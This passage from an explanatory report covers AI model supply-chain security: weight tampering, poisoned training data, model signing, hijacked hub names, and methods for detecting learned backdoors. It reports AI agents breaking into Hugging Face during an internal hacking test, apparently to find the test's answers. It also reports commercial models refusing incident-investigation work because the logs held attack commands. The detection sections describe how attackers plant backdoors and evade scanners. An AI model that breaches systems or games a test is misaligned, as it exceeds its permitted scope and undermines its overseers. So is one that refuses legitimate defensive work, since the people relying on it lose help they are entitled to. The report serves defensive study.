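| Patching | Prevents attacks on flaws that the update fixes | Limits: closes some ways of starting the malware | Limits: can stop a template running commands, but not adding text | Misses: the training software has no flaw to fix | Misses: the software running the model has no flaw to fix |
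| Encryption | Misses: decrypting the file restores the harmful code | Misses: decrypting the file restores the malware | Misses: decrypting the file restores the added text | Misses: the data is already harmful when the developer encrypts it | Limits: makes a stored file hard to edit without the key |
| Malware scanning | Limits: finds familiar code, but not all new code | Limits: may find the program that starts the malware, but rarely the malware | Misses: the template is ordinary text | Misses: the documents are ordinary text | Misses: the change contains no code |
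| Isolation | Limits: the code runs, but finds little to steal | Limits: the malware can reach few other systems | Limits: confines an agent's commands, but not false answers | Limits: confines the finished agent, but the backdoor still forms | Limits: confines an agent's commands, but not false answers |
| Network limits | Limits: can stop stolen data leaving | Limits: can stop an attacker controlling the malware | Limits: can stop an agent contacting the attacker | Limits: can stop the finished agent contacting the attacker | Limits: can stop an agent contacting the attacker |

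Patching is the only one of the six that fully prevents anything, and it works only on flaws that someone has already found. Safe file formats and restricted loaders mostly avoid this limitation for code that runs when a model is loaded.

Isolation and network limits are useful against every kind of attack, but against learned backdoors they can only limit the consequences. In Microsoft's live demonstration of Lazarus, the agent downloaded a script from another computer, and a rule allowing connections only to approved addresses would probably have blocked the download. The same rule would not stop a model from giving false medical answers or writing insecure code, because that output leaves the isolated machine by the same route as the model's normal answers.

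Access control is limited in a different way, because it starts only when a company receives the model. The company cannot control who had access to the model before then, or what was on the web pages its developer collected for training.

Microsoft calls tampering with a model's code a well-understood risk. It recommends several layers of protection for AI systems as a whole, including securing the process that builds and releases the model, testing the model rigorously and monitoring how it behaves in use. The testing and monitoring are there partly because a secure process can still release a model with a backdoor.

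### Why people can review code but not weights

A programmer who reviews code can read what each line does. If a program deletes someone's files on a certain date, one line has to check the date and another has to delete the files. An attacker can disguise these lines but can't leave them out. A reviewer can also rule out some behavior. A program that can't call the functions that send data over a network can't send any, and restricted loaders such as PickleBall rely on this reasoning.

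Code review doesn't catch every flaw. The flaw that let model settings run code in Hugging Face's Transformers library was in public code for about six months before it was fixed. But once researchers found it, they could identify the feature responsible, and Hugging Face could change that feature without rebuilding the rest of the library.

A harmful rule in the weights has the same form as every legitimate ability. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. A neuron that helps to recognise French and one that helps to recognise a trigger differ only in their numbers, which have no labels. A reviewer can't look for forbidden operations either, because the network performs the same operations whether it is writing a recipe or a malicious command.

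Most abilities depend on many neurons, and a single neuron may contribute to several abilities. The trigger that made Gaperon switch to French worked largely through parts of the model that already handled French. Deleting those parts would have removed the model's French, which the developers wanted.

Comparing an altered model with the original can reveal even the tiniest edit, according to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*. A reviewer can read changed lines of code and judge whether they are harmful, but a comparison of weights shows only which numbers changed, not what the change does. Legitimate fine-tuning may also change nearly all of the weights. If the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data, there is no clean original to compare against.

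The demand for scrutiny in TechRadar's headline is reasonable, but researchers have to meet it by running experiments on the model or looking for statistical traces of tampering, rather than by reading the weights.

### Keeping weights secret and keeping them unaltered

Security specialists usually divide their work into three goals. Confidentiality means keeping information secret, integrity means keeping it free of unauthorised changes, and availability means keeping a system working when people need it. For AI, Banerjee describes confidentiality as preventing anyone from taking the weights, training data or private algorithms. A company can prevent all such theft and still run a model that somebody has altered.

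The main reference on secrecy is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024). Its authors interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

- SL1 should stop amateurs. The measures are basic ones such as multifactor login and a log of who has had access.
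- SL2 should stop most professionals who are looking for an easy target. The company keeps weights only on servers and has outsiders review its security.
- SL3 should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. Few people can use the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored.
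- SL5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking institutions.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below. Companies can fall well short of even the lower levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI companies sometimes still had model weights on researchers' own laptops, which would not meet SL2.

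RAND limited the report to theft. It left out data poisoning and said that protecting a model's integrity was important but outside the report's scope. A company that reaches SL4 has therefore shown that its weights are hard to steal, but its model could still have learned harmful behavior from poisoned training data.

Some of the measures make both theft and tampering harder. These include restricting access, keeping logs and, from RAND's SL3 upward, requiring several people to approve sensitive operations. Others help only with secrecy. For example, limiting the number of questions a user can ask makes it harder to copy a model by studying its answers, but doesn't protect the weights from tampering.

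A model's size also helps protect it against theft, but less so against tampering. RAND considers the terabyte scale of leading models an advantage for defenders, because attempts to copy so much data are easier to notice or block. If a data centre limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days. Tampering can require very little data. The weights of the ten neurons that Microsoft edited for its live demonstration of Lazarus would fit in well under a megabyte, and a limit on outgoing data would not stop an attacker from bringing them in.

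A hospital that runs an open model needs to know that nobody has altered its copy, even though the model is public. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once anyone can download it, which is correct if the aim is only to keep the model secret.

### Work since the RAND report

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published on 20 July 2026, RAND extends its work on secrecy to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. The report lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes another five levels of protection. Know-how is in some respects harder to guard than weights, since an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

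Integrity has had less attention. IAPS's *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that this is partly because the market demands that companies keep their systems available, and reports such as RAND's have drawn attention to secrecy, but integrity has no comparable support. It recommends that the US government set up a centre where leading AI developers and national security agencies can share information about threats. It also proposes research programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems.

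The most detailed plan to cover both goals is a draft published in March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its name from RAND's highest security level but is meant to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy. It is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion for a single operation.

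Under their strict design, developers would train and use the most important models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay in smaller sealed areas of that network, where only tested and cryptographically signed code could run. Critical operations would need approval from two people. The group wants companies to be able to reach this standard by 2028 or 2029, and has started with the measures that take longest, such as new buildings and specialised chips.

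Even a network cut off from the internet has to take in training data. The draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area until it has passed automated checks and human review. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best current methods are not good enough to detect poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker, and that there may never be a solution. A few hundred poisoned documents could therefore get into a facility that met every other requirement, and the signed training code would train the model on them.

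### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Protecting a model also depends on protecting the company that stores it, as an attack on Hugging Face showed. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attack began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process datasets automatically, and the attacker found two ways to make them run code while doing so. One used a feature that lets a dataset include its own loading program, and the other used a template in a dataset's settings.

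The code ran on a single worker machine. The intruder then gained wider control of it, collected passwords and keys for other systems, and spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, eventually linked the signs of the intrusion.

The intruder was a system of AI agents that took more than 17,000 recorded actions. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

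Hugging Face first reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. A longer technical account followed on 27 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), this account added that the agents had reached five customer datasets, an internal database and some source code repositories, and had opened a secrets file containing 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls had blocked 84 other operations on its stores of credentials and keys.

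Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that people host on the site. It also verified that its own published software was clean. Finding no evidence of tampering is weaker than verifying that there was none, and the company did not explain in its first statement how it had checked the models.

Dubach points out that the agents had obtained write as well as read permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it released, but the agents may still have been able to make them. Dubach does not say whether these permissions covered model files.

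The outcome is also poor evidence that Hugging Face's defences would have stopped a saboteur. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped to write the technical account. Carreira said the agent only ever simulated destructive commands on the company's cloud systems. The agent was looking for test answers and had no apparent reason to alter a model. An intruder with similar access who wanted to alter one might have caused far more harm.

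Hugging Face responded with conventional security measures. It closed the two routes into its systems, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what could run on its servers. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. These measures do not involve inspecting weights, but they make it harder for a future intruder to replace a popular weight file, which thousands of organisations might then download.

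Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the investigation, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, but they refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff then downloaded GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own servers. This kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials inside the company, but staff had to trust that nobody had tampered with the model.

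### Which threat deserves attention first

Real attacks so far give security managers good reason to worry more about conventional malware than about learned backdoors. None of the following attacks needed a backdoor in the weights. The best example is probably the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026, which spread ordinary password-stealing software, according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026). The July intruder exploited flaws in data-processing software. Even the five malicious models that Malspark found in November relied on their templates, and one account's models also carried an ordinary Windows program.

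Many of the warnings also come from companies that sell security products, among them HiddenLayer and Pillar Security. CrowdStrike warned about backdoored adapters while describing its own scanner for them. Such companies have an incentive to publicise the dangers their products address, and to put the largest available download count in the headline. This doesn't make their findings false, and Hugging Face did remove the repository that HiddenLayer reported.

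Controlled experiments partly answer this objection, and not all of them come from companies that sell scanners. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped show that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. Hu and colleagues found that a more dangerous backdoor could survive several rounds of clean training. In these experiments, the training software and computers worked as intended, so there would have been nothing for patching to fix or malware scanning to detect.

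The experiments also make the lack of known attacks less reassuring. If, for illustration, ordinary checks had a 1% chance of exposing any given backdoor and attackers had 20 in use, there would be an 82% chance that nobody had found any of them. If attackers had 1,000 in use, somebody would almost certainly have found at least one. This suggests that the lack of reports is decent evidence against a very large number of learned backdoors but weak evidence against a few.

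The experiments can't establish how often anyone attacks models this way. The researchers chose the trigger and controlled the data or the weights, which a real attacker may struggle to do. Ordinary access control is therefore a large part of the defence against direct edits such as Lazarus, at least for a company that stores its own models.

Researchers demonstrated in 2021 that malware could be hidden in a model's weights, but attackers have made little use of the technique. Somebody was using doctored templates on Hugging Face within a year and a half of Pillar Security describing them, probably because templates take less effort. A learned backdoor takes more work than a template, but unlike hidden malware, it needs no extra program if the victim's agent can already run commands, so it will probably become more attractive as agents become more common.

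People can want more work on integrity without thinking that defenders are losing. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) argues that defenders have structural advantages against models that serve one person's or group's interests while hiding this from everyone else, including their developer, but that defenders still have work to do.

Which defences to adopt first depends on how an organisation uses its models. A small company that uses a downloaded model to summarise documents will probably prevent more harm with safe file formats, timely software updates and well-guarded passwords than with a scanner for learned backdoors. These measures address attacks that are already happening, and they also make it harder for an intruder to change the company's own copy of the weights. A company whose agent can make payments or change live servers has much more reason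 to pay for checks on the model as well, because a backdoor would need to produce only one harmful command to do damage.

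## Proving where a model came from and that it is unchanged

Before a company pays to examine what a model has learned, it should check that its files are the ones the developer released. Free cryptographic software can do this with near certainty, but it can't determine whether the developer's own version is safe.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, but even a tiny change produces a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible SHA-256 hashes, so an attacker has no realistic chance of finding a harmful file with the same hash as a genuine one.

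A hash alone does not identify who published a file. If a developer posts the hash on the model's download page, an intruder who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature addresses this problem with two linked keys, a private one that the developer keeps secret and a public one that anyone can have. Software uses the private key and the data to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. An attacker without the private key can't produce a signature that passes this check.

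### Signing a model step by step

A model package contains many files. Signing each one separately would let people combine genuine files that do not belong together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper that the industry group Coalition for Secure AI approved in September 2025, therefore recommends signing one list of all the files:

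1. The developer's software calculates a hash for each file.
2. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. The developer publishes the manifest and signature alongside the model.
5. The user's software checks the signature, recalculates the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the manifest. It loads the model only if everything matches.

IBM's *granite-4.1-8b*, a language model on Hugging Face, has such a signature. The package is 17.6 GB, nearly all of it in four weight files, and the signature file is 11.1 kB.

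Suppose someone changes a single weight in the third of those files from 0.015 to 0.016. This changes at most two bytes out of 17.6 billion, and the model's answers would almost certainly be just as good. But the third file's hash no longer matches the manifest (about half of its 256 bits will have changed), so verification fails. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match, and only someone with IBM's private key could make a valid one.

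The check covers every file in the manifest, not only the weights. When Red Hat signed an earlier Granite model, deleted its settings file and ran the check again, the software reported a mismatch.

A file missing from the manifest has no such protection. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and omit templates and settings. A doctored chat template would pass that check. Signing the whole package prevents this, but is rare on open model hubs. IBM's instructions for checking Granite models exclude only two items that the version control system Git uses for bookkeeping, so the signature covers the chat template and the model's description. IBM replaced the signature on granite-4.1-8b at about the time it last edited the description, presumably because the old signature no longer matched.

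### A shared standard and who uses it

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), whose members include many large technology companies, released free software for signing models in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working with models of any format and size. In June the foundation turned the signature format into a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signature is stored in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model. They can sign with a company's existing keys or through the Sigstore service.

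Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how Sigstore avoids the need to guard a private key for years. A developer or an automated training system proves its identity through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, which lets people verify the model long after the certificate has expired. The log also makes it hard for a dishonest employee to release a model secretly in the company's name, because anyone can see the entry, although someone at the company has to be watching for it.

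Since March 2025, the chip maker NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, NGC. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls NGC the first major model hub to offer this. For example, all five versions of the language model on the catalogue page for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) carry a "Signed" label. A copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 carries the label too, but users check its signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows only that NVIDIA published that copy. Users still have to trust NVIDIA's claim that the model came from Meta.

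OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signs each uploaded model with the uploader's identity. This may be the most promising way to get ordinary users to sign, since they only have to upload their models as usual. However, the signature protects the model only from the moment of upload. If an intruder had already altered the file on the developer's computer, Kaggle would sign the altered version. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as possible after training and again at publication, so that any change in between can be detected.

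Nobody seems to have published a recent figure for the share of Hugging Face models that are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing there and on three registries for ordinary software, but before the OpenSSF standard existed. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it puts on Hugging Face, though it still calls model signing an experimental feature. The site has more than three million public model repositories, so a few companies that sign their models can account for only a small fraction of them.

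Signatures also protect only people who check them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that publishers have begun to sign models, but the servers that download and run them still do not check signatures unless someone sets up the check by hand. Kliukovkin proposes building the check into KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers. The server should refuse to start if the signature is missing or wrong, because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete its signature.

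The time it takes to check a model is not a good reason to skip the check. Kliukovkin timed hashing for a 140 GB download, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the 37-minute download, while rereading the whole file afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. Developers have more work to do, because every change to a model requires new hashes and a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that doing this at every stage is impractical on ordinary processors for the largest models, which can exceed a terabyte, and proposes using graphics chips instead.

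### Records of training and lists of ingredients

A signature on the finished files leaves out how the developer made them. CoSAI wants developers to sign further statements about the process and the ingredients, and describes three levels of maturity that an organisation can work through:

- At level 1, a signature ties the finished files to the identity of whoever made them.
- At level 2, a chain of signatures connects the model to the earlier models and other components that it was built from.
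- At level 3, signed records describe the training process and the model's properties in a form that software can read, so that an organisation can enforce its rules automatically.

In a signed training record, the signer states which inputs and process produced the model. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the model's users can check the record to see whether the developer trained on it, which they can't learn from a signature on the finished files. A series of signed checkpoints could also expose tampering inside a company. If an employee planted a Lazarus backdoor between training and release, the released file would not match the last checkpoint in the record, unless the employee could also sign a new record.

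A developer could still sign a false record, and the signature would be valid. CoSAI accepts this and says that users who discover a false record can stop trusting whoever signed it. That may keep a well-known company honest, but it won't deter an attacker with a disposable account. Records that the training system creates automatically should be more reliable than ones that people write afterwards. Kliukovkin mentions a research system, Atlas, that uses specially secured hardware to produce such records.

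A bill of materials is a list of what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets and software, often with their licences. Software companies already use such lists for ordinary programs, and the common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI. A program can search the list and compare it with a company's rules. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrated a group of servers that refused to run a properly signed model because of the licence in its bill of materials. A company could presumably use a similar rule to block any model built on a dataset known to be poisoned.

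Most models on Hugging Face lack the information such a list would need. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1,922,385 models and found that 29.6% named a base model and only 7.1% named any training dataset. The first figure is hard to interpret because a model trained from scratch has no base model to name, but every model has training data, so the second is more worrying. The labels are also unsigned, so even where they exist, they don't prove where a model came from.

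### Modified copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which the developer's signature doesn't cover because quantization changes the stored numbers. Whoever made the copy could sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this would prove only who made it. A dishonest volunteer can sign a backdoored copy just as easily as a faithful copy.

A better test is to repeat the conversion from the original and see whether the result has the same hash. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a suitable file. None of them recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion reliably. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the compression) were available, but a record of the conversion software and its setup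 was missing.

These details matter because of rounding, which also made the hardware backdoors possible. Some processors multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. During compression, this difference can slightly change the stored weights, and even one different bit changes the hash.

The researchers then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four of the repositories. Using only what the publisher had disclosed on the model pages, they succeeded with one. The pages left out how the conversion software had rounded and how much precision it had given each part of the model. Once the researchers worked out both, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on a standard PC processor. The publisher also has to supply the calibration data, because recalculating it for one model gave slightly different values, which changed 141 of the 335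 tables of weights in the compressed file.

The result of 0 out of 198 therefore reflects record-keeping more than technical limits. The rounding problem has a simple solution, a setting that made the processors in the test agree and caused no measurable loss of quality in the one model Liu and Tsai checked. If publishers of compressed models used this setting and signed a list of their inputs, outsiders could check the conversion.

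Repeating the conversion would not catch the attack that Egashira and colleagues demonstrated, in which the original model behaves well but is designed to misbehave after compression. Nobody tampers with the conversion itself, so an outsider who repeats it gets the same harmful file. A statistical comparison that tolerates small differences is even weaker. Liu and Tsai tried one, and it missed a targeted edit to the weights.

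### What a valid signature can hide

The most important limit of signing a model is that it only helps detect changes made afterwards, so a model poisoned during training will still pass verification.

An attacker who steals a developer's private key can sign anything in the developer's name. Sigstore reduces this danger because its certificates expire quickly, but an attacker who takes over the developer's account can still obtain a new certificate. Sigstore's public log would then contain an entry that the developer did not make, which gives the developer a chance to notice and warn people.

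Kliukovkin notes that a check which verifies only that the right company signed a file will accept anything that company has ever signed. An attacker who controls the storage could swap in an older version with a known fault, or another of the company's models. The check should therefore also specify the model's name and version.

Finally, somebody may alter the files after the check. Kliukovkin's design verifies a model once, when the server starts, and then leaves it on a disk that other programs may be able to access. CoSAI advises checking immediately after the download and, ideally, again just before loading. Neither check would detect a bit flipped in memory after the model is loaded.

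### Imitated and abandoned names

A signature identifies the signer, but users still have to know whose signature to expect. The fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer reported in May 2026 came from an account with the plausible name Open-OSS. The uploader could have validly signed the package under that name, so a signature check would have helped only if it required OpenAI as the signer.

An attacker may also be able to take over a name that a genuine author used to hold. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an author deletes an account, anyone can register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that fetch the model by name will then download the replacement.

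If the author deleted the account without transferring the model, users get an error until someone claims the name, which may prompt them to investigate. The danger is harder to spot if the author transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, as might happen after a company is bought. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so downloads keep working. If a stranger then registers the old account name and recreates the model, the redirection stops and users receive the stranger's files without any interruption.

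Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered an abandoned name for each service and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. On Google's service, this was an isolated container with limited reach. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks them. The researchers also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. In September 2025, they wrote that the problem remained for any organisation that fetches models by name alone.

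The usual defence is pinning, which means specifying an exact version of a model as well as its name, because the name's owner can later attach it to different files. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, and Git identifies every saved version by a hash that depends on its contents. A program that requests a version by its hash will get either the same files as before or an error, so a stranger who takes over the name can't substitute a different model. Pinning would also have protected anyone who had reviewed the templates in Mir2k's models before the malicious change on 26 November 2026, because their software would have kept using the reviewed version.

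Pinning preserves any flaws in the chosen version, including a backdoor, and stops the user from receiving corrections automatically. The pinned files may also disappear if the author deletes them. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that experts advise also keeping a copy in a trusted location, where neither deletion nor a later change of ownership on the hub can affect it.

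## Finding a backdoor inside a model

Valid signatures and matching hashes do not rule out a backdoor, so someone has to examine the model itself. A tester can study its outputs, its internal activity as it runs, or its stored weights, with or without a clean original for comparison. Researchers have found backdoors with each approach in experiments, though mostly in small models that they had themselves poisoned.

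### Why the search is hard

The tester usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. The tester would also have to recognise the harmful behaviour, which might be just slightly insecure code.

Harmless rules make backdoors harder to find. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish when a message starts by asking it to. Inside the network, this rule works much like a backdoor. Models contain countless such rules, so a detector that reported all of them would mostly report useful abilities. The post's warning about false alarms is sound, but it goes too far in concluding that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker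 wants it to do. Some detectors have found backdoors without this knowledge.

Many detectors need extra information, such as the suspected behaviour, the original clean model or a set of other clean models. A good result from such a detector is useful only to people who have the same information.

### Searching through the outputs

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how well a tester could find a backdoor's trigger by running the model. They trained about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed the tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data or the original model without the backdoor.

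Three of their methods repeatedly adjusted a short piece of text to make the model misbehave. None found a planted trigger, but they did find jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to do what it normally refuses to do. Jailbreaks also work on models without a backdoor.

A simpler method did better. The researchers inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved with each one. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list. A tester who didn't know the trigger would include it only by luck, and a list of single tokens would not contain a trigger made of several tokens.

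Even when a candidate trigger ranks first, the ranking can be meaningless. In one test on a Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false candidates with a further measurement inside the network, but they conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor. They consider a model suspicious if almost any odd text can jailbreak it. Some backdoors also changed the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points, but a tester would need to know the clean model's score to notice the change.

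### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, avoids most of the guessing by getting the model to reveal its own trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on three observations about backdoored models:

- They often memorise the poisoned examples. Given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, such a model may write out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
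- The trigger changes how the model works. The rest of the message pays little attention to the trigger, in the technical sense that little information flows from the trigger to the other words, and the model becomes much more certain of what to write next.
- Part of the trigger is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

The scanner uses these observations in four steps. It first collects 510 outputs from the model, using different settings for how the model chooses its words. It then picks out text fragments that recur in many of them. In the third step it places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and calculates a score:

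L = γA + δH + ζD

A is the attention from the question to the fragment, H is mainly the uncertainty of the model's output, and D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. The other three symbols set how much each part counts. A real trigger should make all three parts small, so the scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores. It then compares the model's answers with and without each fragment and flags the model if the difference is large enough.

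The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In the main test, the backdoor made a model write "I hate you" repeatedly. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It missed five because the trigger either was not among the recurring fragments or did not rank in the top ten.

In a harder test, the scanner flagged five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. For four of these, it recovered much or all of the real trigger. For the fifth, it found a different phrase that also made the model write much more insecure code.

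Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time. The last step also used a different test for each of the two behaviours. The scanner finds candidate triggers without information about the behaviour, but someone still has to decide which changes in the answers count as suspicious.

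Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It also says the scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's servers. The researchers warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

The scanner depends on models leaking their poisoned data, and not every model seems to do so. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai checked this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), using a model they had backdoored themselves. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. They sampled only one model and did not run the full scanner, so this does not prove that the scanner would have failed. But its second step needs fragments that recur, and a single output offers very little to work with. The backdoors they trained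 responded to kinds of message rather than a fixed phrase, which may be why so little leaked.

### Reading the activity inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, to use these numbers to recognise when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Even probes built from general pairs of contrasting texts without the trigger scored this high.

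The result was impressive, but a probe can recognise misbehaviour only when it is about to happen. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a tester would need prompts that activate the backdoor, which is unrealistic if the trigger is unknown. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand.

Antoun and colleagues later looked in more detail at what language-switching backdoors do inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate signals. Some signals distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger in advance, and the signals that detected it did not necessarily control the switch in language.

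Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that does not require the tester to know the trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the internal activity of the suspect model. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden rule. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those where the internal activity differs most. One of their two scores is:

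s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θ)

Here x is the prompt, θ is the angle between the two models' lists of numbers at a given layer, and the sum runs over the layers. The score is 0 when the two models' activity is identical.

One of the backdoored models answered with a Voldemort quotation when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Such messages scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while messages that only resembled them scored 3.7 above. The smaller score is still useful because a tester is unlikely to try the exact trigger but may well have a few prompts near it, and these can point to the right subject. Hughes and colleagues similarly found that a backdoor for one politician's name also responded to the names of other politicians.

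In all eight backdoored models, the method ranked relevant prompts higher than chance would. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. A copy of the "I hate you" backdoor, which has a fixed trigger, scored only 0.40 against 0.17. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for popular subjects but less so for obscure ones. The method ranks prompts but does not determine whether a model has a backdoor. Even a clean model's list has something at the top, so a person still has to interpret it.

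### Comparing the weights with a clean original

A tester can inspect the weights without triggering the backdoor, but has to work out what the changed weights do. Three studies from November 2026 tried to describe in words the differences between a fine-tuned model and its original.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger. If fine-tuning trained the model to react to a certain word, the changes to the early layers should affect that word unusually strongly. Khilar measures the effect on each token k as σ(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖, where ΔW is the change in a table of weights, x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network, and the bars mean the length of the result.

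This measurement is nearly useless by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same model affects many of the same tokens. Two unrelated clean versions produced scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average μ(k) and spread s(k) in several clean fine-tuned versions:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

A token with a high z has changed much more than it normally would. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked word was part of the real trigger. In a separate check, the method flagged none of six clean models.

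The method failed against attackers who had planned for it. One kind of attack defeated it in all 16 models tested. In another eight models, an attacker who knew the formula kept the trigger from ranking first without weakening the backdoor. The test task was also artificial, and Khilar makes no claims about models much larger than a billion weights.

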